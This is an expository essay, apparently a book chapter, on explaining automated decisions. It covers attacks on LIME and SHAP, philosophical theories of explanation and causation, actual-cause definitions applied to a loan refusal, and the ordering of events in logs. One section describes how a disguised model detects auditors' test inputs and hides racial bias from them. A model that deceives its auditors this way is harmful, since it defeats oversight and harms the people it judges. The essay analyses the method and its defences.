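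The Royal Commission recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. One more sentence in Maya's letter might have been enough: "We assumed that you earned the same amount every fortnight." She would have known at once that this was false and which payslips would prove it.

### Explanations that misdescribe the model

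People who receive a decision from a machine-learning model rarely know how the model reached it, and a regulator may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Both may rely on methods such as LIME and SHAP, which score features by running the model on altered inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that a dishonest developer can make these methods point to a harmless feature when the model decides by race.

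Their attack works because the altered inputs often look artificial. The researchers created such inputs by adding random noise to every feature of a record for LIME, and by replacing some features with typical values from the dataset for SHAP. They trained a detector to separate these inputs from real records, and then built a model that uses the detector. If the detector classifies a record as real, the model's decision depends only on race or gender. Otherwise it depends on a harmless feature. The model therefore applies the discriminatory rule to most real people, but LIME and SHAP base their explanations on inputs that mostly trigger the harmless rule.

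The researchers tested this on data about 6,172 criminal defendants from Florida, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The models predicted whether defendants would reoffend, whether communities had high rates of violent crime and whether applicants were creditworthy. For the first two datasets, the researchers invented a harmless feature that was uncorrelated with race. For the loan data, they used an existing feature that compares the loan rate with income.

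| Dataset | What the biased model used | LIME explanations that switched to the harmless feature | SHAP explanations that shifted away from the protected feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (defendants) | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | Race | 100% | 100% |
| German credit | Gender | 91% | 85% |

In one defendant's case, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 for the original biased model and 0 for the disguised one. The invented feature's coefficient went from 0 to 0.42.

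Suppose an official turns that result into a reason: "The model rates everyone with this feature as high risk, and you have it." The reason is valid because the rating follows from it, but its claim about the model is false. The exact methods that Ignatiev and colleagues used would expose the error, because a solver with access to the model's internals would find people who have the feature but a low rating. An official who relies on LIME would have no sign of it.

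The disguise worked better against LIME than against SHAP. The models that fooled LIME made the same decision as the original biased model on every test record. Those that fooled SHAP matched it on 91% of the defendants, 80% of the loan applicants and 75% of the communities. Where the decisions differed, the detector had presumably misclassified a real record as artificial, so the model applied the harmless rule. About half of the defendants are African-American, so an unrelated rule would match the racial one about half the time. The 9% disagreement therefore suggests that the model judged about 18% of defendants by the harmless feature, and for them an explanation that names that feature would be true.

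With two harmless features instead of one, the attack removed race from first place in only 67% of SHAP's explanations for defendants and 71% for communities. Models designed to fool LIME failed to fool SHAP, so an auditor who used both would have caught some of them. Because the researchers set out to deceive, their percentages don't measure how often LIME and SHAP misdescribe undisguised models. Other researchers have since proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025).

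### Does every input-output method have this weakness?

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that no better algorithm can solve the problem. For any post hoc method that can only submit inputs to a model and read its outputs, they say, there are two models, one fair and one unfair, that receive identical explanations.

Popoola and Sheppard's proof generalises the disguised model. They take an unfair model and keep its answers for real cases, but replace its answers on an auditor's test inputs with those of a fair model. The auditor then sees exactly what a fair model would have produced, while real people still get unfair decisions. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model applies the same criteria to every group.

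This construction works only if none of the auditor's test inputs are real cases, because the model can give only one answer to each input. Slack and colleagues varied the accuracy of the detector in their experiments. When it could not separate altered records from real ones, both LIME and SHAP identified race as the most important feature.

An auditor could use this by taking real defendants' records, changing only the race and submitting both versions. If an altered record matches another real defendant's, the model cannot give it special treatment without also treating that defendant fairly. If the model decides by race alone, the auditor would see its answer change. With a small model, the auditor can even test every possible input. The model Ben's lender uses has only eight, so eight queries would reveal everything it does.

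Popoola and Sheppard's definition of fairness also creates a problem for their proof. They define explanations as fair if people who are alike in every relevant feature receive the same range of explanations, whatever group they belong to. But in the proof, both models receive the same explanation for each input. Since the definition depends only on explanations, it can't classify one model as fair and the other as unfair. The argument is more convincing if "unfair" means that the model's decisions depend on the protected attribute, regardless of the explanations.

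Popoola and Sheppard offer a separate argument from causation. Data about real people show each person with only one race, so they don't show what would have happened to the same person with another. This is a serious obstacle to claims about people's lives, because a person of another race might have had a different school, job or address. It matters much less for claims about a model, because an auditor can change the race field, leave the rest alone and run the model again. Popoola and Sheppard mention such constructed pairs as one way around the problem, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the barrier is permanent.

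Their argument shows that a reassuring report from LIME or SHAP cannot prove that a model ignores race, since a disguised model could have produced the same report. It does not show that testing a model through its inputs and outputs is hopeless, though even complete testing would leave some questions open. For example, Ana's lender refuses her file whether it checks the payslip or the debt ratio first. If the only output is "refused", test applications cannot reveal which check stopped the process, and finding out requires the system's log or code.

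### The asthma case

An explanation can describe exactly how a model uses each feature and still be false of the world. A well-known example is a model for predicting the risk of death from pneumonia, which Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. It scored patients with asthma as lower risk. This matched the hospital records, in which pneumonia patients with asthma had died less often than others. But asthma does not protect people with pneumonia. Those patients had received more intensive care, which reduced their risk.

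Accurate hospital records can still be misleading. Suppose that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die under ordinary care. Patients with asthma would have a death rate of 15% under the same care, but hospitals always treat them intensively, and only 5% die. A model trained on the records correctly learns that asthma goes with a lower death rate. It can't learn the 15% rate, because no patient with asthma received ordinary care.

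"Your risk is low because you have asthma" is therefore ambiguous. It is true if it means that asthma lowered the model's score, or that patients with asthma died less often in the records. It is false if it means that asthma protects people against pneumonia. It is a true answer for a patient who only wants to know why the computer gave her a low score, but not for a doctor deciding whether she needs intensive care, who could do serious harm by acting on it. In the invented example, a hospital that used the score to move patients with asthma to ordinary care would triple their death rate.

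### Why better models and explanations do not settle it

One might hope that this problem would disappear with more accurate models and more faithful explanations. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that it would not, even if both were perfect. They describe a chain with two links:

f ← h ← g

Here f is the real phenomenon, h is a model that approximates it, and g is an explanation of the model. Researchers measure the model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what actually happens, and they measure the explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison tests how the phenomenon produces its outcomes, so even together they can't show that the model works in the same way as the phenomenon.

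Oh and Jin support this with cases in which the problem is progressively harder to detect. The first is a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues, whose neural networks detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays and predicted well on held-out images. Maps of the image regions that influenced the predictions showed that the networks relied partly on the edges of the image and on the markers radiographers use to label left and right. The researchers confirmed this by swapping markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size.

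So the explanation was true of the model, but the markers had nothing to do with the disease. The positive and negative images came from different sources, which the markers helped the networks identify. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps displayed the markers in the same way as cloudy areas of the lung, and researchers could tell the two apart only because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

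Testing at new hospitals worked because the link between markers and disease didn't hold there. Oh and Jin also consider a misleading feature that goes with the disease everywhere researchers can test, possibly how a patient is positioned for the X-ray. Suppose that sick patients are always positioned one way and healthy patients another. A model that reads the position and a model that reads the lungs will then give the same answer for every patient and get the same test results. Adding another hospital doesn't help unless the link between position and disease doesn't hold there.

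A single sick patient in the position used for healthy patients would settle the question, but the data include no such patient. Researchers have to create such a case by altering an image, or find one in a ward that positions everyone alike. Both options require knowledge about the disease or the hospital that researchers cannot get from the model. Similarly, the asthma records include no patient with asthma who received ordinary care.

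In the last case, a model has no misleading feature and predicts the phenomenon perfectly for every possible input, but it may still work differently from the phenomenon inside. Suppose a worker builds a stack of cans row by row, with one can in the top row, two in the next, and so on. One program finds the total for n rows by adding them one at a time, and another calculates n(n + 1)/2. The programs always agree, but only the first one's steps resemble how the stack was built. A faithful explanation of the second program would correctly describe a multiplication that no one performed when building the stack. A reader could not tell from the program's perfect predictions that this explanation doesn't describe how the stack came about.

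One could reply that researchers can build causal knowledge into the model, so that it can represent only realistic mechanisms. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of such a model might describe the world correctly, but they answer that the knowledge would then have come from the researchers' assumptions and not from the model's reliability or the explanation's faithfulness. That is right, but it is a weak objection to the practice if the researchers have good independent evidence for their assumptions.

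Oh and Jin also agree that reliability is enough for some purposes, such as forecasting, which does not require the model to work as the world does. They criticize claims about mechanisms, but acknowledge that a careful scientist would consult earlier research and run further experiments before publishing one, rather than rely only on a model and an explanation. Their argument therefore weakens quick inferences from a list of important features more than careful scientific practice.

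### Explanations as hypotheses

Defenders of these methods can reply that explanations are useful even when they don't establish how the world works, because they suggest what to investigate. Oh and Jin accept a version of this. They distinguish claims about how a phenomenon could work from claims about how it does work, and they accept that a model and its explanation can support the first kind.

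They add that even a hypothesis needs some outside support before it deserves attention. The X-ray networks relied on lung opacity and left-right markers, but no one would fund a study of whether the markers cause infection. Researchers use prior knowledge of the disease to decide which features to pursue. This condition is reasonable for deciding which hypotheses to take seriously, but it may be too strict for a first idea, since a researcher can try out a surprising one when the test is cheap.

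The asthma case shows how a false reading can lead to a useful hypothesis. A doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia would be surprised by the low score and might ask how the hospital had treated those patients. Learning that they received intensive care would suggest that such care could help other people with pneumonia too. Researchers could test this by comparing similar patients who received different levels of care, but even a faithful explanation of the risk model's scores cannot replace that test.

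## How can an explanation be valid and true and still not give the cause?

Ana's debt ratio really was 45%, and her refusal followed from it, but the system had already stopped at the missing payslip. Rechecking the figures or the logic would not reveal the mistake, and neither would applying the theory of explanation that dominated the philosophy of science after 1948. The counterexamples that undermined that theory show what else an explanation needs.

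### Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions

The theory comes from *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948). Its opening example is a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises fast. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. When the heat reaches the mercury, the mercury expands much more than the glass did. This explanation combines particular facts, such as the glass tube and the hot water, with general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together, the facts and laws entail that the mercury will drop and then rise.

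Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an adequate explanation:

- The outcome must follow logically from the explanans.
- The explanans must contain general laws, and the derivation must need them.
- The explanans must have empirical content, so that observation or experiment could test it.
- Every statement in the explanans must be true.

They considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support the explanans, but then an explanation could be correct one year and incorrect the next because new evidence had arrived. People would normally say that it had never been correct. A derivation that meets the other conditions but may be false is a *potential* explanation. Hempel's example in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) was the phlogiston theory, which chemists have abandoned but which would have explained some features of burning if it had been true. "Your debt ratio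 is 55%" is a potential explanation of Ana's refusal.

None of the conditions mentions causes, because Hempel and Oppenheim thought the conditions already covered them. In their view, a set of facts causes an event if, by the laws, an event of that kind follows whenever such facts occur. They also held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether the outcome is already known, so a fully adequate explanation could have been used to predict the outcome if someone had thought of it in time.

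Laws matter in this theory because not every true generalisation explains. The fact that every apple in a basket is red does not explain why a particular one is red. To distinguish laws from other true generalisations, Hempel later used the philosopher Nelson Goodman's test of whether they support claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. The law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure supports the claim that a gas would have expanded if someone had heated it that way. But even if every member of a school board is bald, it doesn't follow that someone else would be bald if he joined. The lender's 40% rule is not a law of nature, but it passes Goodman's test because the lender would also refuse Ana's neighbour at 45%.

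Hempel and Oppenheim themselves noticed that a valid derivation from true premises can explain nothing. The law that all metals conduct heat well implies that the Eiffel Tower conducts heat well if it is metal. A second premise, "If that is so, Mount Everest is snowcapped", is true because Everest is snowcapped. The law and this premise together imply that Everest is snowcapped, so a law about metals appears to explain the snow. Hempel and Oppenheim excluded such derivations by requiring that, with the law taken for granted, one could confirm the other premise without confirming the outcome. This ruled out the Eiffel Tower example, but more ordinary examples proved harder to exclude.

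### The flagpole and the pendulum

A flagpole 10 metres high stands on level ground, and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Since light travels in straight lines, the shadow must be 10 metres long. We can also derive the pole's height from the shadow's length, the sun's position and the same law. Both derivations are valid and all their premises are true, but only the first explains why its conclusion is true. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, credits the example to Sylvain Bromberger and gives the obvious diagnosis that the pole causes the shadow, not the other way round.

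Hempel discussed the same difficulty with a pendulum. If *l* is its length and *g* the acceleration of free fall, the time for one full swing is

t = 2π√(l/g)

so a pendulum 100 centimetres long takes about two seconds. One can calculate the time from the length or the length from the time, but most people accept only the first calculation as an explanation. Hempel suggested that this is because we think we can change the length at will and so control the time, but not the other way round. He found that idea questionable, because we can also change the time at will, by changing the length. He concluded that common sense gives no clear grounds for choosing between the two.

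His reply works only because he assumes that the pendulum stays where it is. On the Moon, where gravity is weaker, each swing takes about five seconds, though the pendulum is still 100 centimetres long. Lengthening the pendulum slows the swing, but slowing the swing by other means leaves the length unchanged. This is why the length explains the swing time and not the reverse, and the formula alone does not show it.

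Bromberger tried to capture the direction of explanation with general laws that contain an "unless" clause. For pendulums in one place, "No pendulum swings with this period unless it has this length" is true, but the converse, "No pendulum has this length unless it swings with this period", is false because a pendulum at rest can have the same length. According to Salmon, Paul Teller showed in 1974 that the method fails even for the cases it was meant to cover.

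Two events can also go together because something else causes both. If a storm always follows a sharp drop in a barometer, the drop can be used to predict the storm perfectly, but it does not explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions cause both. Similarly, sailors before Newton could predict the tides from the moon's position and phase but could not explain them. These cases count against the idea that every prediction from a law is also an explanation.

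### Hexed salt and birth control pills

John Jones takes his wife's birth control pills regularly. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, so John does not become pregnant. In another standard example, someone casts a spell on table salt and puts it in water. All hexed table salt dissolves in water, so this salt dissolves. Both arguments are valid and have true premises, and each uses its generalisation in the derivation, as Hempel and Oppenheim required. But John would not have become pregnant without the pills either, and the salt would have dissolved without the spell.

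Adding information to a valid argument doesn't make it invalid. If being a man guarantees that John won't become pregnant, being a man who takes birth control pills guarantees it too. In an explanation, however, extra information misleads readers, because they assume that the stated reason mattered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Salmon's remark that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

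The minimal sufficient reasons used for machine-learning models deal with this problem by removing unnecessary features. If John's features are "man" and "takes the pills", the procedure drops the pills because "man" alone guarantees the outcome. Salmon likewise notes that technical devices can exclude such cases from Hempel and Oppenheim's theory. But removing features doesn't help with the direction of explanation, since the shadow is needed to calculate the height of the pole. It doesn't help Ana either, because a ratio of 45% guarantees her refusal on its own, so there is nothing to remove.

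Salmon's own first remedy was to replace derivation with statistics. A factor is relevant to an outcome within a group if it changes the outcome's probability there:

P(outcome | group and factor) ≠ P(outcome | group)

The pills are statistically relevant to pregnancy among women but not among men, whose probability of pregnancy is zero with or without them. But different causal arrangements can produce the same pattern of probabilities. For example, the statistics can be the same whether B causes both A and C, or A causes B and B causes C. The encyclopedia therefore concludes that causal relationships involve more than statistical relevance.

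According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Michael Strevens starts with a derivation that follows the causal influences from cause to effect. He then prunes it, removing every premise the derivation can do without or weakening the premise as far as possible. For example, an explanation of why a window broke can leave out whatever affected only the pattern of the cracks. His method would exclude both the pills and the shadow. However, Strevens relies largely on intuition for what it means for a derivation to "mirror" causal influences, so someone must already know which way the influences run.

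### Arsenic and the bus

In an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, a man eats a pound of arsenic, which is enough to kill anyone within a day. A bus runs him over and kills him before the poison can. He did eat the arsenic, and it follows that he would be dead within a day, but the arsenic did not cause his death.

This is *preemption*, in which one sufficient factor produces the outcome before another can. The arsenic didn't cause this death, but it could have, unlike the birth control pills. The causal direction is also right, unlike with the flagpole's shadow, because poison does cause death.

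Hempel's analysis of "*a* caused *b*" gives the wrong answer here. He took the statement to mean that *a* came before *b*, in circumstances where an event like *a* is always followed by an event like *b*. The man ate the arsenic before he died, and death within a day always follows eating it, so by this analysis the arsenic killed him.

A defender of Hempel could reply that the outcome needs a more exact description. The man died of crushed ribs, and a law about arsenic doesn't entail crushed ribs. This reply works when different causes leave different traces. Ana's lender sends the same refusal whichever rule applies, so the refusal has no details that show which rule caused it. Someone would already have to know the cause to describe the outcome as "refused by the payslip check".

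### Does an explanation need a derivation at all?

Michael Scriven attacked the theory from the opposite side. Suppose you reach for a dictionary, catch the table with your knee and knock over a bottle of ink, which ruins the carpet. When someone asks what happened to the carpet, you say that you knocked over the ink. Scriven thought this explanation was complete and that a cave-man could be just as certain of it. Nobody can state an exact law about how hard a knee must hit a table to spill ink, and discovering the laws of elasticity and inertia did not make the explanation any more certain.

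Hempel answered that the meaning of a causal claim is different from the evidence for it. A person can have good evidence that the knee caused the spill without knowing any law, but the claim still implies that some law connects events of these kinds under suitable conditions. Otherwise "the knee caused the spill" would mean no more than "the knee hit the table and then the ink spilled". He compared a causal claim that leaves its laws and conditions vague to a note that treasure is hidden somewhere. Such a note becomes more useful as the location becomes more precise.

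Scriven also thought that if someone asked for a law, it would justify the explanation without being part of it. Hempel replied that explanations leave out particular facts as well as laws. For example, "The ice cube melted because it was floating in water at room temperature" doesn't mention that the water stayed warm long enough to melt the ice. He saw no reason to count missing facts as part of the full explanation but not missing laws.

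Hempel's point about the meaning of the claim is reasonable, but it does not restore the role he gave derivation. A law that nobody can state cannot help anyone check the explanation, and the person who spilled the ink knew the cause without a derivation. Even where the law is known, as with the arsenic, it does not identify the cause, so Ana's lender can produce a perfect derivation from the wrong reason.

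In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon points out that Hempel wrote near the beginning of his essay that an explanation shows the outcome was to be expected, but wrote at the end that it shows how events fit into a network of laws. Salmon wanted to replace "laws" with "causes". His later theory traced physical processes that can carry a mark, as a baseball carries a scuff from one place to another. A shadow cannot carry a mark, so it is not a causal process. But a pill that John Jones swallows travels through his body and would carry a mark. Tracing processes therefore doesn't by itself show which of them made a difference.

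### Changing one thing at a time

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) explains causation in terms of interventions. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must affect Y only through X, override whatever normally sets X, and be uncorrelated with other causes of Y. For example, pushing a barometer's needle down by hand is an intervention on the barometer, and no storm follows. Waiting for bad weather to lower the needle is not an intervention, because the bad weather also brings the storm.

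The same test settles several of the other cases. Cutting the flagpole in half halves the shadow, but lengthening the shadow with a lamp doesn't change the pole. John still doesn't become pregnant if he stops taking the pills, and the salt still dissolves without the spell.

Hempel would have objected that Woodward's account defines causation in terms of causation, since to intervene is to cause a change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and other early defenders of his model wanted to define such concepts without using others from the same family. Woodward's account does not do this, but it is still informative because it specifies which experiment would distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies the outcome. One can often carry out that experiment without a definition of causation.

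Under what lawyers call the "but for" test, a factor is a cause only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. This test needs refining for preemption. The man would still have died from the arsenic without the bus, and under the bus without the arsenic, so neither factor passes the test, although the bus plainly killed him.

*Structural equations*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop, allow a more careful test. Each equation gives the value of the variable on the left in terms of those on the right and, unlike an ordinary equation, means that the left side depends on the right. The flagpole's height would appear in the equation for the shadow's length, not the other way round. To intervene on a variable, one replaces its equation with a chosen value and recalculates everything that depends on that variable.

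### Ana's refusal in equations

Leave aside the fraud flag, which arrived after the refusal. Let D be 1 if Ana's payslip is missing and R be 1 if her ratio is over 40%. S1 is 1 if the payslip check refuses the file, and S2 is 1 if the ratio rule refuses it. The lender's system is then

S1 = D

S2 = R and not S1

Refused = S1 or S2

"Not S1" is included because the ratio rule runs only if the file has passed the payslip check. In Ana's case D and R are both 1, so S1 is 1, S2 is 0 and the system refuses her.

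| What one changes or holds fixed | S1 | S2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | Refused |
| Set D to 0 | 0 | 1 | Refused |
| Set R to 0 | 1 | 0 | Refused |
| Set D to 0 and hold S2 at 0 | 0 | 0 | Approved |
| Set R to 0 and hold any other factors at their actual values | 1 | 0 | Refused |

Supplying the payslip alone doesn't change the outcome, because the ratio rule then runs and refuses her. The payslip therefore fails the "but for" test. But the ratio rule did not actually refuse her. If we hold S2 at 0 to keep that fact fixed and supply the payslip, she gets the loan.

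Joseph Halpern and Pearl built a definition of *actual cause* on this idea. Halpern's modified version of 2015 has three conditions. Let X be one or more variables with actual values x. Then X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if

1. X = x is the case and the outcome occurred;
2. there are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that the outcome does not occur when one sets X to x′ and holds W at its actual values;
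3. no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

D = 1 meets all three conditions when we hold S2 fixed. R = 1 fails the second because, as long as D is 1, S1 is 1 and the system refuses Ana, whatever her ratio is and whichever variables we hold at their actual values. Changing D and R together would get her approved, but the pair fails the third condition because D alone meets the other two. The ratio is therefore neither a cause nor part of one. The same equations describe the bus and the arsenic, if S2 stands for death by poison. If we remove the bus while holding fixed that the arsenic didn't kill the man, he lives.

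The decisive test isolates the effect of the missing payslip by holding the ratio rule's contribution, S2, at its actual value of 0. An engineer could do the same by switching off the ratio rule and running Ana's file with and without the payslip. With S2 held at 0, the ratio rule lets through a file with a ratio of 45%, which the lender's system would never do. That doesn't undermine the test, because it isn't meant to predict the outcome of Ana's next application.

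It matters which component the engineer switches off. If the payslip check is off, the ratio rule runs, and changing the ratio from 45% to 35% turns a refusal into an approval, so the ratio would look like the cause. The 2015 definition excludes this experiment because variables may be held only at their actual values, and S1 was actually 1. Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions were more complicated because they allowed some other values under further conditions.

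### Why inputs and outputs are not enough

Suppose another lender runs both checks on every file and refuses the application if either fails. Its model needs only one equation:

Refused = D or R

Supplying the payslip alone doesn't change Ana's outcome here either, and neither does changing the ratio alone, but this time there is no unused rule to hold fixed. By the 2015 definition, neither is a cause alone, but the two together are, because changing both gets her approved. A letter from this lender should mention both.

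The two lenders make the same decision on every possible file, so they have the same minimal sufficient reasons, "payslip missing" and "ratio over 40%". A score that depends only on inputs and outputs is also the same for both. The nuSHAP scores that Létoffé and colleagues proposed in 2026 would give the payslip and the ratio half the credit each at both lenders. That is reasonable for the lender that runs both checks, but at Ana's lender it gives half the credit to a rule that never ran.

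The two lenders can be told apart only by their systems' logs or code. Philosophers who study *mechanisms* make a similar point about medicine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how.

### What the hearer already knows

A cause is not always an explanation for the person who asks. Halpern and Pearl therefore define explanation relative to a set of situations that the hearer considers possible. In outline, a statement explains an outcome to her if

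- the outcome occurs in every situation she considers possible;
- in every one of those situations where the statement is true, what it states is sufficient for the outcome and is a cause of it;
- no part of the statement could be dropped;
- she considers it possible that the statement is true, and possible that it is false.

Suppose Ana knows the lender's rules and that it refused her, but not whether her payslip is on file or how the lender calculated her ratio. Three situations are possible: only the payslip is missing, only the ratio is too high, or both. "Your payslip was missing" is an explanation, because the missing payslip causes the refusal in both situations where it is missing. "Your ratio was over 40%" is not an explanation, because the high ratio causes the refusal only if the payslip is on file.

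An employee who has already seen that the payslip is missing learns nothing from being told so. She may want to know why it is missing, and "the web form lost it" could explain the refusal to her. An explanation for Ana also has to include the relevant rule if she doesn't know the lender's rules. That rule is much like the unstated law in Hempel and Oppenheim's theory.

The definition nearly combines the tests of validity and causal soundness, but it doesn't guarantee truth. If Ana's payslip had arrived, "your payslip was missing" would still meet every condition, because she considers it possible. It would be a potential explanation in Hempel and Oppenheim's sense, and the lender would have to check the file to find out whether it was true.

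### Why this and not that?

Tim Miller's survey of explanation in the social sciences adds that people usually ask *contrastive* questions, about why one thing happened rather than another, and often leave the alternative unstated. Bromberger had noticed something similar in the 1960s. If someone asks why a live oak keeps its leaves in winter, one can reply that all live oaks do. Salmon reports that Bromberger thought this reply rejects the question instead of answering it. The reply denies the question's suggestion that the tree is unusual.

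The right answer for Ana depends on the alternative she has in mind. If she asks why the system stopped at the first check instead of going on to check her ratio, the answer is the missing payslip. If she asks why it refused her instead of approving her, the missing payslip is only part of the answer, because approval also required a lower ratio. A friend with a payslip and a ratio of 30% differs from her in both respects.

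Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's contrastive explanations are the smallest sets of features whose change would flip the output, and they also include both. This makes them useful to someone planning to apply again. They are not lists of causes, because the ratio is part of the answer to "why not approved?" even though it played no part in the refusal.

### Who chooses the model?

The conclusion that the payslip caused Ana's refusal depends on which equations describe her lender. Without S1 and S2, the model becomes "Refused = D or R", and the ratio counts as part of the cause. This happens although the refusal itself hasn't changed and the shorter model still predicts every decision correctly.

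There is good reason to prefer the longer model here, because S1 and S2 stand for steps that the system's log records. In other cases, it may be unclear how much detail to include. Philosophers have debated this using a well-known model of how nerve cells fire, which includes the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane but not the molecules responsible. Carl Craver considers the model a mere sketch of the mechanism, while others reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. It takes some knowledge of the system to tell that, in Ana's case, the order of the checks matters and the voltages in the lender's processor don't.

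Adding detail to a causal model doesn't always settle whether something is a cause. Halpern showed in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2016) that as one adds variables, the answer can switch between yes and no without end, even if each addition preserves all the earlier relationships. The result doesn't imply that ordinary cases are this unstable, but it does mean that an actual cause is always a cause relative to some model, so anyone who disputes the verdict can dispute the model.

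The definition also admits too many causes. Ana would have got the loan if the branch manager had approved her file by hand, so the manager's failure to approve it is a cause. So is the inaction of everyone else at the lender who had the power to approve it. To deal with this, Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock rank situations by how normal they are. An imagined change counts only if it leads to a situation at least as normal as the actual one. If managers never overrule the system, the manager's inaction is no longer a cause, but it remains one if the manager's job that day was to review refusals. Halpern also showed that, with suitable assumptions about what is normal, adding a variable can change the answer to whether something is a cause from yes to no, but adding more can't change it back.

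However, this ranking could rule out the payslip as a cause. The test that identified it as the cause required the ratio rule to pass a file at 45%, which is unusual for this lender and might count as more unusual than a missing payslip. Ranking the situations differently would avoid this, but then we would be choosing the ranking to get the verdict we wanted.

Researchers have often tested definitions of actual cause by comparing them with intuitions about invented cases and adjusting the definitions when the two disagree. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), Sander Beckers instead derives his definition from the use of actual cause in communicating and learning a causal model. His models also allow the same causes to have more than one possible result, which standard structural equations do not. The new definition gives almost the same verdicts as his earlier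 ones. This is some reassurance that the intuitions reflected something useful, but it doesn't settle which variables belong in a model.

Who gets the blame can also depend on what people consider normal. The lender may consider a complete application normal and so blame the missing payslip. Ana may think lenders normally send a reminder before refusing anyone, and so blame the lender for not sending one. They can name different causes even if they agree on every equation and every log entry.

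## Why does the order of events matter?

A reason is *temporally sound* only if the cause comes before the effect and is still operative when the effect occurs. Ana's fraud flag fails the first condition because it arrived five minutes after the refusal. If the lender had instead flagged her file last year and removed the flag in March, the flag would have come before the refusal but failed the second condition, because there would have been no flag for a fraud check to find when she applied.

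A cause can still have effects after it is gone, through something it left behind. If last year's flag had blocked uploads and Ana's payslip was missing as a result, the flag would have helped cause a refusal months after it was removed. Checking the second condition therefore means looking for an unbroken chain of effects from the cause to the outcome.

Both conditions concern when the reason acted. It doesn't matter when someone wrote it down, and official reasons often come after the decision.

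### The eclipse

A valid derivation can run from later events to earlier ones. On 12 August 2026, people in Iceland and Spain saw a total eclipse of the Sun. Suppose an astronomer measures the positions and speeds of the Sun, the Earth and the Moon in October. She can use the laws of motion to calculate past positions as well as future ones, so she can derive that there was an eclipse in August. Her derivation is valid and meets Hempel and Oppenheim's other conditions. But the Moon's position in October did not cause the August eclipse, just as the flagpole's shadow did not cause the flagpole's height.

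The Moon's later positions depend on its earlier ones, although either can be calculated from the other. We can see this by imagining an intervention. If something had knocked the Moon off course in September, its October position would have been different, but the August eclipse would still have happened. The same knock in July would also have changed the October position, and it could have prevented the eclipse.

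Allowing only premises about earlier times excludes the October positions and the late fraud flag, but it does not exclude every premise that fails to give a cause. The barometer falls before the storm, and the man swallowed the arsenic before the bus killed him, so both premises would still be allowed.

### After is not because

Inferring a cause from order alone is a fallacy called *post hoc ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this"). This fallacy is unrelated to post hoc explanations, which are explanations that someone constructs after the outcome.

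It is easy to blame a computer outage on a change that came just before it, because engineers change large systems all the time. A company that makes 200 changes a day averages about eight an hour, so a failure usually follows several recent changes. The order of events rules out changes made after the failure, but it doesn't show which of the eight made in the hour before is responsible. If engineers undo one of those changes and the system recovers, that is better evidence that the change caused the failure, provided the system would not have recovered anyway.

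### When timestamps mislead

Even the order of events can be hard to establish. Each machine stamps its log entries with its own clock, and clocks drift. A clock that gains 20 millionths of a second every second is 1.7 seconds fast after a day. Machines correct their clocks over the network, but small errors remain, and these can make events on different machines appear in the wrong order when they happen only thousandths of a second apart.

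Suppose a database fails at 12:00:00, and a web server that depends on it fails one second later. If the database's clock is two seconds fast, the logs show the web server failing at 12:00:01 and the database at 12:00:02. An engineer who sorts the entries by time and requires a cause to come before its effect will wrongly rule out the database failure as the cause.

In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined an order of events that needs no clocks. He called it "happened before". A process here is a program whose steps come one after another. Event *a* happened before event *b*, written a → b, if

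- *a* and *b* are in the same process and *a* comes first, or
- *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its arrival, or
- there is some event *c* such that a → c and c → b.

If neither event happened before the other, Lamport calls them concurrent, whatever their timestamps. In the example, suppose the database sent an error message as it failed, and the web server failed on receiving it. A message can't arrive before it is sent, so the database's failure happened before the web server's.

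Programs can track this order with counters. Each process raises its counter at every event and attaches the current number to every message. A process that receives a higher number than its own raises its counter above that number. If *a* → *b*, then *a* has the lower number. The reverse doesn't hold, because concurrent events can also have different numbers.

The relation a → b means only that *a* could have influenced *b*. It narrows down the possible causes of *b* but does not show which of them actually caused it, so concluding from a → b alone that *a* caused *b* is still the post hoc fallacy. The relation can also miss influences that travel outside the system. If an operator sees an alert and telephones a colleague, who restarts another machine, no recorded message connects the alert with the restart.

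### AWS, October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) database DynamoDB failed in Northern Virginia, and so did many services that depended on it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how two automated processes performed routine actions in a harmful order.

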